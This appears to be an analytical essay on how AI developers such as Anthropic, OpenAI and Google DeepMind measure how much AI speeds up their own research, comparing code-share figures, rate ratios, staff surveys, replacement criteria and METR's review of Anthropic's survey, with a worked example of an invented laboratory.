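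How much AI helped in the baseline period is unknown. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026, which would imply a lower average for the two preceding years and put the multiplier below 1.9x. But after reading METR's assessment, he said he had been seriously wrong. By his own conversion, an AI-driven speedup of 1.6x would require a researcher uplift of about 3.3x, roughly twice his April estimate for Anthropic's staff.

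### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Most of the policy's conditions support Cotra's view that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. An AI share of 80% is clearly a substantial part of the doubling, and even half that share might qualify. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next twelve months, which makes further acceleration likely. However, METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times and was not confident in its final one.

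The doubling itself is in doubt. METR's central judgement is about 2x, but its baseline may have been slow, and the policy's baseline is the fastest extended progress without AI. If that progress was even a fifth faster than METR's baseline, Anthropic would need a rate ratio of 2.4x on METR's scale to count as doubling under the policy. Compared with progress without AI, the company could be above or below 2x, depending on how much Claude contributed before October 2025. Cotra's reading is reasonable, but the published 1.9x is too low to support it unless one relies on the words "or expect".

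Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, neither accepted nor rejected that reading when METR published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though exactly how much was hard to determine. In the statement, which ETV Bharat prints in full, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them on the grounds that the details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could give other laboratories a roadmap, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He thought the company had made the right decision, but he was still weighing it.

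That argument holds for the techniques Anthropic uses to train its models. It is harder to see how a rival could train faster by learning the size of a growth rate or the share of it that METR attributes to AI. But some of the strongest evidence for a cause probably consists of details about which parts of training have sped up and how.

McCandlish promised a report within weeks on the speed of progress inside Anthropic and on where the company stood against its policy. Before that report came out, Anthropic amended its share-sale filing on 10 November to state that it had met the policy's threshold. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Eight days earlier, the filing had said only that the company might meet the threshold imminently.

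In the Mythos 5.2 system card, dated the day before the new filing, Anthropic says that the model does not meet the threshold but warns that this assessment is uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is going. Basing the decision on expected acceleration also has a practical advantage, because by the time a doubling is indisputable from the slope, the company will have been working at the faster pace for months. But the expectation is harder for an outside evaluator to check than an existing slope, because Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

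When Zinner checked on 12 November, Anthropic had not announced the decision separately, and the newest entry on its policy page was still the August risk report. The company had repeated in the Mythos 5.2 card that it would soon publish more on overall trends in acceleration.

In an essay of 30 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify either start date, and that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait.

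Both measures will make the next slope estimate harder to interpret. If strong models arrive two months later because Anthropic chose to wait, the rate ratio falls even though AI speeds up the research as much as before. To estimate AI's contribution in 2027, an analyst would have to correct for the delay, which requires dates that only Anthropic has.

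## Asking whether AI can replace a researcher

To apply a replacement criterion, a laboratory names a kind of researcher and judges whether AI could do that person's whole job. The criterion can be applied to a single model, whereas estimating a slope requires several. A yes-or-no answer is convenient as a trigger for safety measures, but two laboratories that both answer no can mean different things, depending on which job they have in mind and what help they allow the AI.

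### What the criterion has to specify

An entry-level researcher usually works on a problem that someone else chose, with a supervisor who notices mistakes. A senior researcher decides which problems are worth the computing power. AI may well be able to do the junior job long before the senior one. A criterion that requires AI to replace a whole team is harder still to meet, since a team also has to divide up the work and settle disagreements.

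Whether AI can replace a researcher depends on which tasks count as part of the job, which is not always obvious. Researchers also interview candidates, explain results to colleagues and remember which strange results came from faulty machines. If a laboratory counts all of these tasks, AI could write and run every experiment and still not replace a researcher. But AI could pass a test limited to well-defined tasks while people still did most of the thinking.

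Human researchers have supervisors too, so a fair test can't require AI to work without one. The amount of supervision still matters, because a supervisor who has to correct an AI system every twenty minutes is doing much of the job. A system that needs one conversation a week resembles a junior employee.

Small differences in reliability can change whether AI counts as able to replace a researcher. Suppose a project has 20 steps, AI gets each one right 95% of the time, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, AI completes 36% of such projects. At 99% per step, it completes 82%. A laboratory that required success on half of all projects would therefore change its answer from no to yes after a gain of four percentage points per step. An AI system that catches its own mistakes, as people do, would complete more projects than these figures suggest.

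A criterion may also limit the AI's cost and the time allowed for adapting it to the job. Much of that work is building scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. Better scaffolding can make the same model much more useful, so a model that fails the test today might pass in three months.

### The developers' thresholds

In early 2026, Anthropic used a test based on an entry-level researcher at the company. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own thresholds.

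The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. "Critical" means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise this either by an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists or by AI producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so these definitions may have changed.

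Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, AI reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost. A separate level covers substantial acceleration of AI progress, such as twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. The company has since revised the framework.

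OpenAI has also set two goals for its own research. In an October 2025 livestream, chief executive Sam Altman called it plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. These goals describe what the company wants to build, whereas the framework levels are meant to trigger precautions.

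| Test | What AI must be able to do | Alternative based on the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's entry-level test | Replace an entry-level researcher | A separate criterion, at 2x |
| OpenAI, High | Help as much as a mid-career engineer assigned to each researcher | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | Surpass human research scientists | 5x the pace of 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Do the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost | A separate level, with 2x as the example |
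| OpenAI's research intern | Carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction | None |
| OpenAI's automated researcher | Advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision | None |

OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels are far apart. If each assistant counts as one extra worker, "High" doubles the workforce, which under the AI Futures Project's square-root rule is equivalent to everyone working 1.41 times as fast. With Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55, research then goes only about 1.2 times as fast. "Critical", stated as a rate, is 5x. A laboratory could double or triple its pace of progress and still be between the two levels.

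By November, OpenAI's researchers seemed to think their AI had passed the description of "High". In an internal poll, 27 of 28 said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The question matches the level's wording so closely that OpenAI probably designed it to test whether the model had reached that level. A researcher might prefer the model because it answers at once and can run as several agents at the same time, even if it couldn't do everything the engineer could.

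### Sixteen opinions on Claude Opus 4.6

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had to establish that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. The model scored so high on most of the automated tests of its ability to work on its own that they could no longer rule out much. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR examined in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

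The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an "L4", an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, within three months, given modest improvements to scaffolding and tools. Eleven of the 16 people who answered chose the lowest available option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Anthropic messaged those five to clarify their answers. It concluded that they either had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly said so. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR considered the summary inaccurate and suggested reporting that, after the follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic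 to correct its report.

The company may have understood all five correctly, but it checked for misunderstandings in only one direction. Nobody contacted the eleven, so if some of them had imagined a harder threshold than the one in the question, their answers still counted as evidence that the model was safe. METR thought a direct conversation might also push people towards the less alarming answer. It saw only summaries of the follow-ups and found no sign of strong pressure in them, so it rated this a minor issue.

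METR regarded the answer options as a more serious problem. Someone who put the chance of replacement within three months at 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 45%. If all sixteen respondents had put it at 40%, Anthropic could have published the same result, but a 40% chance would hardly support the company's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low.

The survey's wording may have influenced the answers too. Its title mentioned ASL-4, the safety level at which Anthropic would need stronger safeguards, and respondents read in the opening sentence that the company would use their answers to help rule that level in or out. The main question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also doubted that people can judge what a model they have only just started using could do with better tools.

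Sixteen people are also too few to give much assurance, even if all of them agree. If 17% of a large staff disagreed, a random sample of 16 would include no one who disagreed about one time in twenty. In this case, almost a third had initially given a higher answer.

### Why METR still agreed

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found that the evidence in the report was not enough to show this. Given only that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

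METR agreed largely because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months after its release without any credible report of it substantially automating any of the sciences that matter for this risk. METR's own evaluations supported the same conclusion. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes, results on the Capabilities Index and an analysis of how staff used the model, which METR found meaningful but not sufficient.

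Evidence from months of public use arrives too late to inform the decision to release a model, and there is none for models that a company keeps for internal research, where any acceleration would start. A laboratory that wants to apply a replacement criterion in time needs a better internal test.

METR recommended adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. It also recommended surveying more people, wording the questions neutrally and describing how long each person had used the model. It also suggested tracking the efficiency of the company's algorithms and its spending on research inputs, which might reveal an acceleration earlier than surveys would.

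Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, which METR hopes to narrow to a right to redact. In this case Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR published a fairly critical account of its survey.

### Acceleration before replacement

METR's broadest objection would have applied even to a perfect survey. Anthropic argued that because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, the risk from automated research was low for the time being. METR was uncertain whether this conclusion followed. AI might take over all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people kept choosing the overall direction. Progress could then speed up enormously even though a test for full automation would still be negative.

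A test of whether AI can replace a junior researcher should give a warning earlier than a test for full automation, because junior researchers mostly carry out other people's plans. The warning can still come too late if AI speeds up people considerably before it can replace any of them. METR's November findings of a roughly doubled pace, with AI mostly assisting people, fit this description. In a statement that ETV Bharat printed, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

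A positive result on the entry-level test would not establish the pace of progress either. A laboratory could replace its junior staff with AI and gain little if it had few of them, or if their experiments already spent most of the time waiting for chips. The gain would be larger if the laboratory could run thousands of copies of the AI cheaply and had enough senior staff to direct them. This is one reason Anthropic and Google DeepMind have separate criteria for automation and acceleration.

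### Grading the work task by task

A graded scale can measure partial automation, which a replacement criterion misses. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes one, modelled on O*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. O*NET's own tasks are too broad for this purpose. For example, one task listed for computer research scientists is analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost anything they do.

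Epoch AI instead lists over sixty tasks in six categories covering a laboratory's research. It splits a task in two if AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times, and pays particular attention to decisions that call for judgement, such as whether to try a training method at a larger scale. It then grades each task from 0 to 5.

| Automation level | AI's role | The person's role |
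|---|---|---|
| AL0 | None | Does everything |
| AL1 | Occasionally handy, for example for looking things up | Works much as before |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives and reviews everything |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the decisions and puts the pieces together |
| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects and approves |
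| AL5, autonomous | Does the task from end to end | Has little or no involvement |

Epoch AI calls its grades quite subjective and the list a first attempt. It also points out that AI might advance research without automating every task on the list. For example, people write memos to tell colleagues what they found, but AI systems may have other ways to share results. The list could also miss new tasks, such as checking the work of a hundred agents.

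Anthropic's R&D Automation Index applies this scale to the company's own work. Mint explains that Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages. For August 2026, the index put over 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development at AL3 or higher, 26% at AL4 or higher and none at AL5. The 90% includes the 26%, as Campbell (2026) notes in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, so at least 64% of the work was at AL3.

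A company could use this distribution to report truthfully that AI does large parts of nearly all its research, that AI leads about a quarter of it, or that AI does none of it autonomously. The first claim would suit an announcement to investors, and the last would suit a statement meant to reassure regulators. Anthropic published all three figures, so readers can see how much the result depends on the cutoff.

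The zero depends on the definition of AL5. Epoch AI allows "little or no human involvement" and grades each task separately, so monitoring a training run could reach AL5 even if people still chose every experiment. In Mint's account of Anthropic's version, an AI system at AL5 would identify a problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without any human involvement. This definition combines several of Epoch AI's tasks into one. Some work that Anthropic places at AL4 might count as AL5 under Epoch AI's wording.

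### What a rise from 1% to 26% can mean

In February, less than 1% of Anthropic's work was at AL4. The increase to 26% could mean that Claude took over tasks that people used to lead, but it could also come from new work.

Suppose that in February a team did 100 tasks and Claude led one of them. By August, the team still leads the same 99, and Claude leads 35 small ones, most of which nobody would have bothered to do before. Claude's share has risen from 1% to 26% (35 of 134), although it has taken over none of the tasks the team led. An index based on a fixed list of tasks with fixed weights would avoid this problem, but it would become outdated as the work changed.

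Measuring AI's share of the work also requires a rule for how much each task counts. If AI leads three of ten kinds of task, and those three take up 10% of staff time, its share is 30% by kind of task and 10% by staff time. Weighting tasks by their importance to progress would be more useful, but people would disagree about the weights. The 26% is hard to compare with another company's figure unless both companies used the same rule.

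Records of the work may also overstate AI's contribution. An agent logs everything it does, whereas a researcher who changes her mind about an experiment on the way home may leave no record of it. If she later types a one-line request and the agent carries it out, the log makes it look as though the agent did most of the task, even though her decision might have been the hardest part.

Claude models assigned the grades for the index. They could misjudge how much direction a person gave, especially between AL3 and AL4, which differ in whether someone closely directed the work or only supervised it. Switching to a newer Claude model between two measurements could also change the grades even if the work stayed the same. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard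 method. Anthropic could estimate the size of the error by having employees grade a sample of the same records without seeing Claude's grades.

The increase is probably too steep for these problems to explain fully. Anthropic had reason to watch this boundary in particular. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes one concern, that AI that leads may begin to make more consequential decisions, such as choosing the direction of research.

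Even a perfectly measured distribution of grades is consistent with different overall speedups. Suppose the shares refer to the time each kind of work would take without AI, with 10% below AL3, 64% at AL3 and 26% at AL4. If AI makes the AL3 work 1.25 times as fast, the AL4 work 3 times as fast and the rest no faster, the work as a whole goes 1.4 times as fast. If those factors are 2 and 10 instead, it goes 2.2 times as fast.

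### How often OpenAI's agents need help

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the first of its two goals, a research intern. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company based the announcement on its own measurements. People still set its research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

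OpenAI's definition of an AI "intern" requires only the ability to do certain tasks, and doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much direction it may receive. The word "intern" suggests much more, since a human intern learns the organisation's habits, notices when an assignment makes no sense and may become a permanent researcher.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that people had to help OpenAI's agents more than half the time on tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* is more exact, reporting that over half of the successful runs in the previous six months had at least one human intervention. Because this figure counts only successful runs, it doesn't show how many tasks the agents failed even with help.

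A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* of 18 November, estimates how often agents succeed on their own.

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The two reports measure different things. If agents eventually completed 70 of 100 long tasks, 35 of them without help, their unaided success rate would be 35%, and half of their successes would have needed help. According to Infobae, OpenAI also warned that some of the improvement might come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. If researchers learn what agents do badly and stop giving them those tasks, the success rate rises even if the model hasn't improved.

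Success rates differ greatly by kind of work. Agents working alone succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A project that needed one task of each kind would succeed without help 7% of the time if the results were independent, and at most 25% of the time if they were not. This is only an illustration, because the rates come from separate tasks rather than whole projects, but it shows how an agent can do one part of a researcher's job well and still be far from replacing the researcher.

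People also still did most of the choosing of what to work on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI sorted its agents' work using Epoch AI's categories and found growth in all of them, although high-level planning stayed rare. Researchers who worked on pretraining for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every idea they considered central. Infobae reports a change with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. One researcher credited Codex with key insights during their work together, and another said his own idea started working well only after Codex suggested a modification.

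Credit for research ideas is hard to divide between people and AI, so "AI had no original ideas" may become as hard to verify as "AI wrote 80% of the code". Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. Some said that agents lacked research taste, the judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing, but one had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

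OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. If a team of ten would accept losing four people, six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without them. Having agents is then the same as having 1.67 times as many people or, under the square-root rule, everyone working 1.29 times as fast. With Greenblatt's exponents, the headcount answer implies that agents make research about 1.15 times as fast, and the computing answer about 1.17 times.

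The close agreement may be a coincidence, since the answers are guesses about a hypothetical trade and the exponents are uncertain. Three months may also be too short for the full effect of losing colleagues to show. But by these answers, agents could be worth 40% of a team's staff while speeding up its research by less than a fifth, even if they couldn't do any one member's whole job.

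## One laboratory measured under every definition

This section applies each definition to the same invented laboratory. Before AI, its researchers spent half of their time coding and half on everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. AI now writes 90% of the lines of code and makes coding five times as fast, but does not speed up the other work. The researchers still spend half of their time coding, as they would if the elasticity of substitution between code and other work were 1. The labour exponent is 0.55, Greenblatt's best guess, and the laboratory has the same computing power as it would without AI.

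| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code share | Given | 90% |
| Task speedup on coding | Given | 5x |
| Code output multiplier | The same hours at 5 times the speed | 5x |
| Researcher uplift | 5^0.5 | 2.24x |
| Research progress multiplier | 2.24^0.55 | 1.56x |
| Replacement criterion | AI does nothing for half of each job | No researcher replaced |

The laboratory could truthfully publish any of these results. The 90% and 5x figures are consistent because the laboratory now produces five times as much code and people write a tenth of it, which is half as much as they used to write. At 1.56x, the laboratory makes as much progress in a year as it would in almost 19 months without AI.

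If AI was already speeding up progress by 1.3x last year, its added contribution makes this year's pace only 1.2x last year's (1.56 divided by 1.3). A graph of the models' improvement could still show a much larger jump. Suppose the laboratory has also tripled its computing power for experiments since last year. With a compute exponent of 0.45, that alone multiplies the pace by 1.64, so the models improve 1.96 times as fast as last year if new improvements are no harder to find. "Twice as fast as last year" would then be roughly true, although AI's added contribution was 1.2x.

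A staff survey could produce three more answers. In a 40-hour week, researchers now spend 20 hours on coding that would take 100 hours by hand, and 20 hours on other work. Someone who considers her present tasks would answer 3x, because they would take 120 hours without AI and now take 40. Someone who considers her old tasks would answer 1.67x, because they used to take 40 hours and would now take 24. Both calculations are correct, but neither measures the uplift, which is the increase in the value of her output. Someone who estimated that would answer 2.24x under the laboratory's assumptions.

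If the survey asked how many employees AI is worth, the right answer would be still higher. Under the AI Futures Project's square-root rule, employees who work 2.24 times as fast are equivalent to five times as many employees working at the old speed. "Five times" could therefore describe the laboratory's coding speed, its code output or its effective workforce, while its research is about 1.5 times as fast.

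The laboratory could also grade its work on Epoch AI's scale. If AI leads all of the coding and none of the rest, it leads 50% of the work measured by the hours staff spend on it, but 83% measured by the hours the same work would take without AI.

### When the assumptions change

Those figures can all be correct even though they differ, because each is based on a different definition of speedup. People who use the same definition can still get different figures if they make different assumptions about how research works, and then at most one of those figures is correct.

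Suppose every experiment needs a fixed amount of coding and a fixed amount of other work. AI still makes coding five times as fast, but the same laboratory now gets a speedup of only 1.67x per researcher and 1.32x in progress. The table shows the results for this case and for three other elasticities of substitution.

| Elasticity | Code output | Time spent coding | Researcher uplift | Progress | Coding speedup needed for 2x progress |
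|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.67x | 17% | 1.67x | 1.32x | None is enough |
| 0.5 | 3.1x | 31% | 1.9x | 1.43x | About 240x |
| 1 | 5x | 50% | 2.24x | 1.56x | About 12x |
| 2 | 8.3x | 83% | 3x | 1.83x | About 6x |

With fixed proportions, even infinitely fast coding yields at most 2x per researcher, because the other half of the job takes just as long. Progress then reaches at most 1.46x, so the laboratory can't reach a 2x threshold unless it also makes the other half of the work at least 1.76 times as fast. With an elasticity of 1, a coding speedup of about 12x is enough to reach the threshold.

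An elasticity of 0.45 is the threshold below which no coding tool, however fast, can double the laboratory's progress. A safety team that assumed fixed proportions could therefore watch coding become 50 times as fast and see no reason to reconsider, while a team that assumed an elasticity of 1 would have raised an alarm much earlier.

The laboratory could use its records to find out which elasticity is closer to the truth, because each implies a different code output and a different share of time spent coding. With fixed proportions, code output grows by only 1.67x, and coding shrinks to a sixth of the working week. If output has grown fivefold and people spend as much time coding as before, fixed proportions can't be right, unless much of the new code is unnecessary or people code more than is useful.

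The labour exponent is harder to check because the laboratory's records of code and hours would be the same whatever its value. With everything else as in the original example, progress is 1.27x if the exponent is 0.3 and 1.76x if it is 0.7. The share of time that coding took before AI matters about as much. Progress is 1.30x if that share was 30% and 1.86x if it was 70%.

These uncertainties compound. For the same fivefold speedup of coding, in a laboratory where coding took half the time, fixed proportions with a labour exponent of 0.3 give 1.17x, while an elasticity of 2 with an exponent of 0.7 gives 2.16x. Both figures use the same definition of progress, so only measuring the elasticity and the exponent would close the gap.

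### Anthropic's figures side by side

The invented laboratory's code output resembles Anthropic's in early 2026, when output per person was 5.8 times the old level. But Anthropic's published figures come from different months, groups of people and methods, so putting them all under one definition would not be enough to make them comparable.

It can also be unclear which month a figure covers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports a figure of 26% for AI-led work in August, but according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew the roughly 15,000 tasks behind it from July's work records. Anthropic sorted the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades.

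Under the replacement definition, Anthropic has published only qualitative judgements. In July, it judged Claude Opus 5 "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 repeated this judgement in September and added that internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace attributable to AI.

| Figure | Month in 2026 | Quantity | Baseline | Who measured |
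|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | March | Researcher uplift, self-reported | The same kinds of projects without AI | Anthropic, polling 130 research staff |
| 52x | April | Speed of a training program | The unimproved program | Anthropic, in a fixed test |
| Below 2x | April | Research progress multiplier | Progress without AI | Anthropic, by conversion from a staff survey |
| Over 80% | May | Code share, merged lines | None | Anthropic, from its code records |
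| 90% or more | By June | Code share, including scripts | None | Anthropic's leaders, by estimate |
| 8x | April to June | Code output multiplier | 2024 | Anthropic, from its code records |
| 26% | August | Share of R&D at AL4 or higher | None | Claude, grading Anthropic's records |
| Below 2x | August | Pace of progress | The policy's baselines | Anthropic, in its public risk report |
| 1.97x | August | Pace of progress, from one leading indicator | An earlier pace | METR, from the private risk report |
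| No | September | Replacement criterion | Anthropic's scientists and engineers | Anthropic, for Opus 5.5 |
| At least 1.5x | September | Pace of progress | An earlier pace | Anthropic, for Opus 5.5 |
| 12x | October | Productivity, self-reported | Work without AI | Users of the best internal model, in Slack polls |
| 1.7x | By early November | Rate ratio | An earlier pace | Anthropic, for Haiku 5.5 |
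| 1.9x | October | Rate ratio | The pace before October 2025 | METR, from Anthropic's benchmark scores |
| Threshold met | November | Expected doubling of the pace | The policy's baselines | Anthropic, in its share-sale filing |

The table has no row for task speedup, because the closest figure comes from a single case. After a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the cause in about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days. Assuming eight-hour days, that is a speedup of 8x to 12x. But Anthropic picked the case to illustrate what Claude can do, so it is weak evidence of the average speedup.

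### Figures that fit together

One way to test the figures is to apply the invented laboratory's assumptions to the three quarters of Anthropic's code output that Kwa reports. If the other figures are far from what the code output implies, the difference needs explaining.

| Quarter | Code output | Answer for present tasks | Researcher uplift | Research progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5x | 1.8x | 1.6x | 1.3x |
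| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8x | 3.4x | 2.4x | 1.6x |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8x | 4.5x | 2.8x | 1.8x |

The third column shows the speedup staff would report in a survey if they compared their present tasks with doing the same tasks by hand. The figure for March is 3.4x, fairly close to the 4x in Anthropic's poll. Output rose fast during the quarter that ended in March, so the figure for that month alone would probably be higher. The poll and the code records are therefore compatible if staff were thinking of their present tasks.

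They are harder to reconcile if 4x was the true uplift. With 5.8 times the code, AI would have to make all of the other work about 2.8 times as fast. Some of Anthropic's evidence suggests that Claude helps with that work, but not by that much. The company collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the person's 64% of the time. In another 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. An assistant that often spots mistakes but seldom improves on good decisions is useful, but it seems unlikely to nearly triple the speed of choosing and interpreting experiments.

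Anthropic's April verdict also agrees with the code records. The records imply that research moves at 1.6 times its pace without AI, and that overall progress moves at about 1.4 times its pace without AI if a third of that progress comes from larger training runs. Kwa quotes the company as describing the acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment", which is also true of the invented laboratory.

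The September verdict can be consistent with METR's 1.97x for August because it covers only "AI-attributable" acceleration. METR estimated that AI caused four-fifths of the acceleration in October. If the same share applied in August, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.78x. The company could honestly report that its measures didn't show a doubling caused by AI, even though its models were improving almost twice as fast as before.

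The 1.9x for October also passes. It describes the whole period since October 2025, so it should be compared with an average over several quarters. The converted research pace averages 1.56x over the three quarters in the table, and METR's estimate of AI's share implies 1.72x if nothing but AI had changed. The two agree reasonably well, even though they draw on separate kinds of evidence, benchmark scores and code records. However, METR's wider range, which Infobae gives as 1.3x to 3x, would include almost any plausible conversion.

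AI writing over 80% of the code is consistent with it leading 26% of the research and replacing nobody. Code that Claude writes under close direction counts towards the 80% but belongs at AL3. At AL4, researchers hand over whole tasks but still have to decide which ones. The 52x can't conflict with any of these figures, because it measures a program rather than people's work or the pace of research.

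### Differences due to time

Some of Anthropic's figures differ only because they were measured months apart, such as the successive values for code output and the rise from 3x to 52x in the training-code test. The increase in AI-led work from under 1% to 26% probably also mostly reflects the time between measurements.

The gap between Haiku 5.5's 1.7x and METR's 1.9x comes from the unreleased models that only METR included, and has little to do with time.

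Time explains only part of the rise in self-reports from 4x to 12x. If code output kept growing as it did between the first two quarters of 2026, it would reach about 15x in the fourth. Staff thinking of their present tasks would then report about 8x. The remaining factor of 1.5 could come from help with other work, from exaggeration, or from the October polls covering only users of the best model. This estimate extrapolates from two quarters, so the true gap could be much larger or smaller.

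At 15x, the same conversion gives an uplift of 3.9x, and research moves at 2.1 times its pace without AI. Anthropic's statement in November that it expected a doubling would then look unsurprising. Dividing by Kwa's central estimate of padding would lower the pace of research to 1.8x, which is short of a doubling.

### Figures that still conflict

The smallest conflict is in Anthropic's wording of the baseline for its 8x. If the baseline covered 2021 to 2025, instead of ending in 2024, the average would include some of the growth in 2025. If output climbed evenly during 2025, from the old level in the first quarter to 2.5 times that level in the last, the five-year average would be 1.15 times the 2024 level. Eight times that average would be 9.2 times the 2024 level. Researcher uplift would rise from 2.8x to 3.0x, so the ambiguity hardly matters for the rest of the calculation.

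The sources conflict more over how much a given uplift speeds up progress. Taken at face value, October's 12x uplift would make research 3.9 times as fast by Greenblatt's exponents, and overall progress about 2.9 times as fast. That is barely within METR's range and far above its central estimate. Either the staff overestimated their uplift or uplift speeds up progress much less than Greenblatt assumes.

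Anthropic took the second view in April, when it wrote that a doubling would need an uplift about ten times as large as the 4x its staff reported. The two versions of that conversion worked out earlier turn 12x into 1.6x with a constant exponent and 1.9x with a fixed period of waiting for experiments. METR's estimate of AI's share also implies a multiplier of 1.6x if AI gave no help in the baseline period, and 1.9x if it helped by 1.25x. If one accepts Anthropic's method, the staff ratings fit METR's own results rather well, even though METR treated those ratings as very weak evidence.

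Greenblatt's view fits them too, if uplift roughly doubled between his April estimate and October.

| | Uplift in spring | Progress in spring | Uplift in October | Progress in October | Uplift needed for 2x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff are right and progress responds weakly | 4x | 1.3x to 1.6x | 12x | 1.6x to 1.9x | About 40x |
| Staff overestimate and progress responds strongly | 1.55x | 1.2x | 3.3x | 1.6x | 5.3x |

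The published figures don't show which of these accounts is right, because each account reaches a similar pace from a different uplift. The code records offer some support for the lower uplifts, since they convert to 2.4x to 2.8x for the first half of the year, closer to Greenblatt's estimate than to 12x. But the conversion assumes that researchers spent half their time coding and that AI helped little with the rest. Measuring uplift without relying on staff impressions would help much more than another poll.

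Whether a doubling requires an uplift of 40x or 5.3x matters for Anthropic's November decision, which rested partly on expected future models, according to Zinner. If it still required 40x, Anthropic would have to expect its staff to become more than three times as productive as even the October polls suggested, or count on other causes to contribute, which the policy allows. If 5.3x is enough, the next model or two could plausibly provide it. The November decision is therefore easier to understand if Anthropic no longer believes its April estimate.

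## How a developer could report the lowest figure, and what would prevent it

The invented laboratory codes five times as fast with AI and makes progress 1.56 times as fast. If it wanted its speedup to look small, it could report a figure well below 1.56x without publishing anything false, because it chooses the comparison, which models and people to include, and how to word the result. A laboratory that wanted to impress investors could use the same choices to report a higher figure.

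### Choosing the comparison

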